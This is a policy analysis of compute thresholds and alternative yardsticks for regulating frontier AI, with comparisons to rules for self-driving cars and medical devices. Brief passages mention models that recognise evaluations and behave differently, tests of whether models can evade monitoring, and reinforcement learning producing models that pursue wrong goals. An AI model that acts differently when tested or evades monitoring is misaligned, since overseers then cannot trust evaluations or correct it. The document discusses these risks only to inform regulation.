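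The count is also somewhat uncertain. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to generate an attempt at a task, and training on the attempt takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is about a quarter of the total. If it trains on only one in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every six used in training, or about 77% of the total.

The EU counts all of that generation, but the American laws do not mention it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2.6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning of this kind. Its total is 1.06 × 10^26 if the generated attempts are counted and 8.6 × 10^25 if they are not, so it could argue that it is below the American threshold. The laws are probably better read as counting the attempts, but the state has not had to decide.

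### Distillation

Distilling a model takes less compute because a stronger model, the teacher, has already been through the compute-intensive training. The EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured what a small model can learn this way. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher and five smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. Each student learned from 1.3 million general questions, paired with either the teacher's plain answers or its full written reasoning. The largest student, taught with reasoning, scored 90.4% on general multiple-choice questions, against 95.4% for the teacher. The gap was wider on open-ended mathematics, where the student scored 74.7% and the teacher 92.1%.

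The extra training used very little compute by the law's standards. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, or 6.5 billion tokens in all, training the 14-billion-parameter student on them would take about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and the teacher would use about 2.9 × 10^20 to write them. The total is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. A firm that trained somebody else's open model this way would also be far below the one-third threshold for modifications, so it would not count as the provider of a new model.

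Distilled models are usually less capable than their teachers, which limits the problem as long as the rules cover the teachers. But a model distilled from a very strong teacher may still be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they chose the threshold.

### More computation for each answer

None of the three laws counts compute spent on inference towards its threshold. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in one attempt out of 20. An attacker who runs it 60 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, if the attempts are independent. The extra runs add no training compute. Repeated attempts work for hacking because the attacker can see which one succeeded. They work less well where checking an answer is as hard as finding it, or where the model makes the same mistake every time.

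Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last. This makes heavy inference expensive for a company serving millions of users, but less so for a criminal who needs only one success. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model compensated with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and a hundredfold saving is probably rare.

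Deployers can also extend a model's capabilities by connecting it to tools and memory. If the firm that builds such a system has trained no model itself, no training threshold applies to it. Regulators could monitor inference instead, but Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

### Who gains

A fixed threshold favours developers with good algorithms over those that rely on large pre-training runs. If one company's methods are a year ahead of another's, and efficiency rises sixfold a year, the leader might need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that takes the follower 3 × 10^26. California would then class the follower as a frontier developer, but perhaps not the leader. Leading laboratories guard their best methods, so this advantage can go to incumbents. According to McCandlish, Anthropic believes it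 trains more efficiently than other developers.

Distillation helps firms that are catching up if they can access a strong model's outputs, while heavy inference helps firms whose customers will pay for slow, expensive answers.

There is no public evidence that any developer has changed its plans because of a threshold, for example by cutting a training run short or choosing distillation. Such changes would be hard to detect, because few developers publish their compute totals and the EU accepts rough estimates. But ordinary incentives to economise are probably enough to explain what developers do. Cutting the compute for a run of 10^26 operations tenfold would save about $72 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, many times the cost of ten compliance specialists. US export controls on advanced chips have given Chinese developers another reason to economise. Anthropic, the clearest case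 of a leading developer below 10^26, has asked for a lower threshold.

### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, can accept most of this because they want thresholds only as a first filter. Ansari, who would add rules on inference, also considers thresholds a useful pre-screen. Catching some harmless models is acceptable, because testing will clear them. Missing a dangerous one is more serious, because nobody then has a duty to test it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, but California's law has no equivalent power.

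California could instead keep the threshold up to date. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the department's duty to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited reach but says its value depends on whether the state keeps updating what counts as frontier. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. If capable models fall below the threshold, the state won't get required reports on the models it needs to learn about.

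Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it would cover more Claude models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold would burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. He also said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that this was wrong for most of the year's Claude models, which were trained with less than ten times the threshold.

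Sacks has a better point about cost. In October he warned that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Training runs of 10^25 operations do get cheaper each year, but a revenue test like California's would address most of his objection.

In November a report for Governor Newsom went further, recommending state standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, this would remove the gap below the threshold, but every small developer would have to bear the cost of complying.

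### Applying the three tests

Two developers with equally capable models can have different duties if one used more training compute. The difference is modest in California, where the duties are mostly reporting, and larger in the EU.

Each year, risk explains less of the difference in how the rules treat models above and below the threshold. It still justifies asking less of a small distilled model that is clearly weaker than its teacher, but not of a model that advances the frontier and falls below the threshold because its developer found a cheaper way to train it.

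It is too early to call this lock-in. California's law is little more than a year old, and no developer is known to have gained a lasting lead from these rules. But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, and an annual recommendation does not bind the legislature. At a sixfold annual gain, a legislature that took three years to act would be using a threshold more than 200 times out of date.

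## Other yardsticks for frontier AI and the methods each favours

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would keep compute as the proxy. Other proposals would drop compute and instead measure how well a model predicts text, test what it can do, look at the size of the company that built it, or ban systems with certain traits. Each option would cover a different set of developers and reward different ways of building AI.

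### Perplexity

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit a text that the model did not see in training. Researchers look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the logarithms over all *T* tokens:

*loss* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_T*)/*T*

*perplexity* = e^*loss*

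*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates loss and perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The loss is 1.54 and the perplexity is about 4.6, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Developers usually measure them on the base model, which is the model after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning.

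In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. On OpenAI's test, which uses computer code, GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.90, or a perplexity of about 2.5. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he wrote that he did not know what they would be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

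Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that without shared rules cautious laboratories would fall behind. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

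Perplexity thresholds fix one fault of compute thresholds. Two base models that predict text equally well face the same limit, even if one developer used a fifth of the other's compute. For this reason, Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

There is also a safety argument for watching pre-training in particular. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning its models write out before they answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki reported that better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. A limit on perplexity would slow that kind of progress, which is the hardest for OpenAI's monitors to follow.

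### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Kaplan responded on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he thought a limit based on loss alone had three faults. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

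| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit set just below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too.

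Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart in much the same way. The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely after pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the industry. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity would have tracked progress much better in 2026 than in 2024.

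In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point rate for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts we can assume that the result carries over to the leading laboratories, but if it does, a limit on pre-training would at most halve the pace of progress. I expect a smaller slowdown, since companies that could not improve pre-training would move people and chips to other methods.

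Kaplan's second objection is that developers can game the number. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that changes to training can easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, however capable it is. Developers could also use subtler tricks that would be harder to spot.

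Even honest developers would get figures that don't match. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. One splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, so their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. If the rule barred average losses below 0.70, only the second model would break it. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first.

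Dividing a model's total loss by the number of characters in the text corrects this fault, because the number of characters is the same for every model, whatever tokens it uses. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the total loss corresponds to the smallest size to which the model could compress the text. Developers would also have to use the same test text, one that none of their models had seen. At present each laboratory uses its own.

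The third fault is that if a rule limits only pre-training, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), and it says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company with so many environments would do fairly well under a perplexity limit, so this objection is not obviously self-serving.

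Kaplan would keep the loss figures but add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the laboratories would check the numbers.

### Testing what a model can do

Of all the yardsticks, capability tests are the closest to a performance standard. They measure how many of a set of tasks a model completes. A rule could cover any model above a certain score, whether the developer reached it with a huge training run, better algorithms or distillation. The AI Act already lets the European Commission consider benchmark results when it decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

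A test stops distinguishing the leading models once ordinary models also score well on it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A legal threshold of 85% set in 2023 would have covered only the leading models at first, but ordinary ones within two years. A threshold of 95% would never have covered any model, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that has not been trained on the answers cannot score much above 93%.

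A combined index like Epoch AI's can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. But whoever chooses the tests influences who is regulated. A model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else might also get an unremarkable average score, so a threshold on the average would favour developers of narrow but dangerous systems.

The cost of testing a model depends on the kind of test. Suppose a written exam has 2,000 questions and each answer takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million. The exam costs $200, which any start-up could afford. If a hacking test has 50 tasks and the model attempts each one 20 times at $150 an attempt, the test costs $150,000, not counting pay for the specialists who build the targets and check the results. Transformer's warning that start-ups would suffer without compute thresholds applies to the second kind of test. A government could use the first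 kind to decide whose models must take the second, although a written exam is a poor guide to what a model can do when it works on its own.

A model's score also depends on the tools it is given. Suppose a model solves 30% of the hacking tasks when it can only write text, 55% when it can run programs and read the error messages, and 70% when another firm adds software that divides the work among several copies of the model. If the threshold is 60%, the developer is below it and the other firm has crossed it without training anything. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold therefore has an incentive to test with poor tools. The law could require developers to test with the best tools available, but someone may write better ones a month later.

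Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it, which would distort the result. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, capability tests also come too late for duties that should start earlier, such as protecting a model from theft during training.

### Regulating the company

California and New York use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties, but only among those that have passed 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes making the company itself the main trigger for regulation. One option it discusses is a threshold for annual spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion.

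They argue for this partly because compute thresholds are weak, but also because many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A laboratory may use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or someone may steal its methods, and neither danger depends on the size of the training run behind its latest product. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

Research spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose, because a revenue test like the one in New York's amended law misses a laboratory that relies on investors' money rather than sales. A revenue test without a compute threshold would also cover a supermarket chain that had trained one small model.

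A model is just as dangerous if a small company trained it, and as capable models get cheaper, more of them will come from companies below any spending threshold. Defenders of these thresholds can answer that the largest developers usually reach a new capability first, so regulating them gives everyone else some warning. This has held for most capabilities so far, but a warning does not oblige smaller companies to do anything.

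Drafters would also have to say which spending counts. A company that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software would meet the test unless the law excluded it. To exclude it, drafters would have to describe the kind of AI the law covers, which is the problem the company test was supposed to avoid.

Accounting can also affect which laboratories pass a spending threshold. Suppose two laboratories each pay their researchers $600 million a year. One buys chips for $1.5 billion and spreads the cost over five years, which adds $300 million a year. The other rents similar chips for $500 million a year. Only the renter passes $1 billion, and renters tend to be younger companies.

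*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulation will become more diffuse once pre-training is no longer the only route to better models. It recommends more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators can watch. Such a bottleneck would have to be something every development path needs, as compute seemed to be in 2023.

### Lists of forbidden traits

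Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

A list of traits has some attractions. It applies to a cheap model as much as to an expensive one, and it names the thing that legislators are afraid of. But most traits come in degrees, and a ban needs a line. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Even that could mean several things:

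- a researcher lets AI finish lines of code in a training program
- AI writes the whole program and a researcher reviews it
- AI proposes and runs experiments while researchers choose the direction
- AI decides what to train next and trains it without asking anyone.

A ban that covered the second item would stop ordinary work at the leading laboratories. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and METR found that AI help probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A ban on the last item alone might not affect anyone yet. Reason's objection is therefore a good argument against loose wording but a weaker one against a ban itself.

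A ban on using AI systems as researchers would make laboratories rely on human ones, which favours an established company with thousands of staff over a start-up with twenty people and many AI agents. But it would also keep the leading developer from using its best model to pull further ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a milder measure, under which a laboratory that trains a new model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it to develop more capable AI. Companies behind the frontier would lose nothing from the wait.

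Bans on traits also give companies a reason not to test their systems. If it is illegal to have a system with a listed trait, the companies that test most thoroughly are the most likely to discover that they have broken the law. A legislature would need to protect companies that look for a trait, find it and report it.

### Four developers under five rules

Suppose four companies sell AI products in the United States. The first trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The second has an equally capable model that took 6 × 10^25. Both use the same tokens and the same test text. The third, a small firm, distilled its model from a stronger one and used 5 × 10^24 operations in all. The fourth trains no models and builds agents on other firms' models. The table applies a 10^26 threshold and four alternatives with invented limits, and assumes that each triggers the same duties.

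| Rule covers a developer with | Large run | Efficient run | Distiller | Agent builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes (3 × 10^26) | No (6 × 10^25) | No (5 × 10^24) | No (none) |
| A base-model loss below 0.72 | Yes (0.70) | Yes if the saving came from better pre-training (0.70), no if reinforcement learning made up the difference (0.78) | No (0.85) | No (no base model) |
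| A capability score above 160 | Yes (165) | Yes (165) | No (150) | Only if the rule tests finished products (175 with tools) |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes ($4 billion) | Yes ($1.5 billion) | No ($30 million) | No ($200 million) |
| AI that can do AI research unaided | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if its agents can do it |

The two laboratories have equally capable models, so a rule about the danger of models ought to treat them alike. The compute threshold does not, and the spending rule does so only because of the budget assumed here. A laboratory that reached the same capability on $600 million would not be covered by the spending rule. Capability tests and the trait ban treat the two laboratories alike by design.

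None of the five rules covers the distiller, which is reasonable while its model is clearly weaker. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the capability that takes 6 × 10^25 operations today will take 5 × 10^24 in less than a year and a half. The distiller could then match today's best models, and only the capability test and the trait ban would cover it.

The agent builder has the most capable product in the table, but most of the rules don't cover it. The company that supplies its model may have duties, but it tested the model without the builder's tools. Extending the rules to finished products would close this gap, but it would also cover many small software companies that have never trained a model and may not know how to test one.

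The effect of each limit would also change over time. At Ivanov's rate, models with the same loss would score about 21 points higher after three years, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3, so a fixed perplexity limit would allow steadily stronger models. A fixed capability score would keep its meaning for as long as the test remained usable, but more companies, including smaller ones, would cross it each year. The spending limit would still cover the largest companies, but the cost of building any given capability would fall below it.

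## Writing rules that more than one path can meet

Any single measure used to regulate frontier AI favours some developers, just as most rules for cars and medical devices favour some manufacturers. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by stating the result they want or by letting each firm make its own case that its system is safe. They can also include a procedure for correcting a proxy measure once it stops working. Governments have tried each of these approaches, mostly in the past few years.

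### Britain's driving test for software

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a car drive itself on public roads if it can do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary decides whether a car meets that test, guided by a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in June as part of *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

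The draft sets the standard at the level of "careful and competent" human drivers and lists ten principles, most of which describe behaviour. A car should obey traffic law, keep control when something unexpected happens, adapt to the weather and deal safely with pedestrians and emergency crews. None of the principles mentions lidar, a steering wheel or a number of test miles, so the same principles would apply to Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Each car would still need type approval, a separate check against technical standards, which may include equipment rules.

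The government considered tougher and looser standards. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had suggested three possible levels: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so "careful and competent" is stricter than it sounds. Some respondents wanted a higher standard, but companies objected that nobody had defined a measurable one. The government also feared that going beyond the planned international rules would delay deployment.

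Examiners need something more concrete to look for. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering judging automated lane keeping against a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This approach could favour software that imitates people. A car that slows down earlier than most drivers might be safer but still seem hesitant to an examiner.

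The tenth principle could also favour firms already testing in Britain. If a company compares its car with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers, so Waymo's American miles would count for less than miles driven in London. The requirement is reasonable for safety because British traffic keeps to the left.

The "careful and competent" test has no track record yet. Britain has no self-driving cars in service at scale, and Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, counted a couple of dozen test cars in the capital in October, all with safety drivers. People in the government's workshops found the phrase ambiguous without further explanation. Until officials have approved or refused several cars, developers can't be sure how careful a car must be, and the firms that deal with the examiners most often will probably find out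 first.

### The FDA's performance criteria

The FDA has used a similar approach since 2019. Its *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* lets the maker of a familiar type of device show that the device meets published criteria, instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. For bone screws, the criteria cover twisting strength, the torque needed to drive the screw in and resistance to being pulled out, according to the blog post *A Pathway to Faster FDA Approvals*. A maker may use its own test methods but may then have to send the agency more of its data.

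Mulero (2019) reported in *CDRH Revamps 510(k) Clearances With ‘Safety and Performance Based Pathway’* that the FDA wanted this route to be the main form of 510(k). Medtech Insight reported in *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future?* that the agency's head of devices expected it to become the "pathway of choice" for many companies.

The FDA's web page on the *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* lists ten eligible types of device, including surgical sutures, catheters and soft contact lenses, but no software. The agency's *2024 CDRH Innovation Report* gives the number of devices authorised through several other programmes, but for this pathway it gives only the number of guidance documents, which is ten.

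The FDA describes the pathway as an extension of an older short form, the Abbreviated 510(k). In *FDA 510(k) Clearance Trends 1995-2026*, Chen (2026) found that Abbreviated applications made up about 1% of clearances in 2025 and 2026. If the FDA's records count the new pathway under that heading, it accounted for at most about 30 of the 3,225 clearances in 2025.

One reason is that FDA staff have to write criteria for each type of device and revise them whenever the underlying technical standards change. Michael Morton, a consultant, told Mulero at the outset that the agency was "taking on a whole bunch of work".

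The pathway also gives little help to makers of unusual devices, who need it most. A maker must still name a predicate to show that its device has the same intended use and that its technology raises no new safety questions. The FDA bases the criteria on how well existing devices perform. A suture made of a slightly different thread could qualify, but a glue that replaced sutures probably could not. The main benefit is that a firm doesn't have to buy a competitor's product to test against, which helps a small company but does not open the market to a new development path.

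### Safety cases

Under a performance standard the regulator chooses the test, whereas in a safety case the developer proposes the evidence and has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough. California now requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, and a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which could take effect in early 2027, would also require one.

Suppose two companies want to run robotaxis in the same city, and each has to show that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps into the road at night. The first company's car has lidar, so it submits track tests showing that lidar detects people in the dark. The second company's car has only cameras, which reliably see a pedestrian 40 metres away. Its software takes half a second to react, and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At a speed *v* the car needs

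0.5*v* + *v*²/8 metres

to stop, which comes to 40 metres when *v* is 16 metres a second, or about 36 miles an hour. The second company could therefore promise to stay below that speed at night. New Jersey's sensor clause would exclude its car at any speed, while a safety case would let it trade speed for hardware.

Writing a safety case costs about as much for a small fleet as for a large one. If six engineers at $200,000 each work on it for a year and an outside reviewer charges $300,000, the case costs $1.5 million. That is $750 a car for a fleet of 2,000 and $75,000 a car for a fleet of 20. A regulator could reduce the cost by publishing cases it has accepted, with trade secrets removed. But later firms would copy the accepted argument, and a company whose design did not fit that argument would be in much the same position as a device maker without a predicate.

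A safety case also depends on the people who check it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish". Products with long records are the most likely to get this easy treatment, so a regulator without expert staff may favour incumbents even though the rule is open to everyone.

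### Correcting the threshold for a single model

The EU's AI Act has two ways to correct errors made by applying its compute threshold. One lets a developer contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to submit its arguments when it notifies the Commission, and to show that the model "exceptionally" does not present such risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the case has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run that went badly could submit test results showing that its model is far behind the most capable ones.

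The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which start with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. A very efficient model would look harmless by those measures, but the Commission can also consider benchmark results and the number of users, which are more likely to reveal its risk. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

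The Commission first has to know about the model. A developer whose training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP will almost certainly notice. Article 52 also seems to require any developer whose model has "high impact capabilities" to notify the Commission, whatever the training compute. But a developer below the threshold would have to decide for itself that its model has these capabilities, and would gain nothing by doing so, so the Commission would probably have to find such models itself.

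Even so, rebuttal and designation together let the Commission correct mistakes in both directions, which few of the other rules allow. An exemption under Part 555 helps a car that the federal standards wrongly exclude, but NHTSA has no way to add a requirement for one risky car that meets them. California's SB 53 has neither procedure. The Commission's enforcement powers are only months old, so it is too early to tell how readily it will accept a rebuttal or designate a small model.

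### Keeping the threshold current

Correcting models one at a time becomes impractical if the threshold is wrong for most of them. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission would make the change by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The process could be quick, but the Commission must first decide that a change is necessary, and it had not done so by September 2026.

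California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to send its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can work out before training if the law will apply.

Neither law settles whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler say it could be lowered as algorithms improve, or raised if cheaper computing brings small firms over it or if models just above it prove harmless. Reasons to raise it and to lower it can apply in the same year, and no single number can account for them all. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with another measure, such as capability tests or the number of users.

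Carp argues that US institutions adapt too slowly to new technology and that lawmakers should plan to revise rules instead of trying to perfect them at the outset. A legislature could write the revisions into the statute, much as a change control plan settles a medical device's updates in advance. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations could fall to a third of its level each year unless the regulator decided otherwise. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year, the threshold would then be eight times too high, whereas an unrevised threshold would be 216 times too high.

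### Passing the test and missing the aim

Regulators have preferred performance standards for decades, but *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the case for them was still largely theoretical, with little evidence on how well they work in practice.

In the best-known failure, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2009 that met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. The cars' software detected the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and switched on the full emission controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring emissions from cars as they drove on ordinary roads, and the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

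*The Law of the Test* (2017), by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines how performance standards, which leave firms free to choose their own designs, also let them design for the test. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that gave clean results in the laboratory but saved fuel on the highway by polluting more. Cheating also distorts competition, because rivals that comply honestly have to pay for equipment that works outside the laboratory.

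A standard can fail even when manufacturers comply with it honestly. For years the US crash standard tested airbags with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. Manufacturers fitted airbags powerful enough to stop that dummy, and NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the dead were children or small adults. The agency later added smaller dummies to the test.

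Regulators can make a test harder to game by changing its conditions without notice and by measuring the product in ordinary use, as the EU has done for car emissions since 2017. The redrafted sensor clause for New Jersey would need the same protection, because a company that knew exactly which glare and rain conditions the state would test could tune its software for them.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

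The most direct performance standard for a robotaxi would be a limit on the number of people it kills or injures. The British government rejected a numerical target, partly because companies would not have enough data for years and officials would learn the results only after the cars were on the road. It also doubted that some police forces' collision records were reliable enough for local comparisons.

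Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the amount of data in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile and drives *n* miles, the chance that nobody dies is about e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, that chance has to be 5% or less at the human rate:

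e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = 3.0/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover enough miles to judge their rate of fatal crashes. They would complete the 50,000 miles in California's permit rules in 20 hours. Those miles can expose an obvious fault, but they provide almost no evidence about deaths.

Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so a fleet can produce evidence about them much sooner.

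| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

However, requiring no incidents is harsh. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cover the required distance without one only 5% of the time, and a fleet with half the human rate only 22% of the time. Requiring more miles and allowing some incidents is fairer. Over 20 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injuries. If the state accepted a fleet with eight or fewer, and each injury came from a separate crash, a fleet at the human rate would pass about 3% of the time and one with half that rate about 63% of the time.

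Injuries are still a proxy for deaths. A car might be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic but have a rare fault that matters only at high speed, so a state should be cautious about assuming that a good record on city streets will carry over to motorways.

Waymo's record is much longer than anyone else's. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. An earlier, peer-reviewed Waymo study, which the British government cites, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Only a large error in the human benchmark could account for gaps this size.

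A rule based purely on results would therefore suit Waymo, the only company anywhere near 275 million miles. Even Waymo might fail a strict rule, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. A legislature would have to decide whether to count such deaths. If Tesla's 42 driverless cars in Texas each drove 200 miles a day, they would need 90 years to reach 275 million miles, but only about 15 months to reach the 3.9 million needed for injuries. A company that does not yet have permission to remove the driver cannot collect any of these miles.

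Regulators can avoid this trap by letting a newcomer expand in stages as it builds a safety record. Suppose its cars are five times as dangerous as human drivers. Over 4 million miles they would be involved in about 0.2 deaths and 15 injuries on average, so the state would almost certainly notice the problem before anyone died. The first million miles would produce about four injuries, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have four or more less than 1% of the time. The state could stop a fleet with that record and let one with a good record add cars. A fixed cap, such as the 2,500 vehicles allowed under a federal exemption, does not rise as evidence of safety accumulates.

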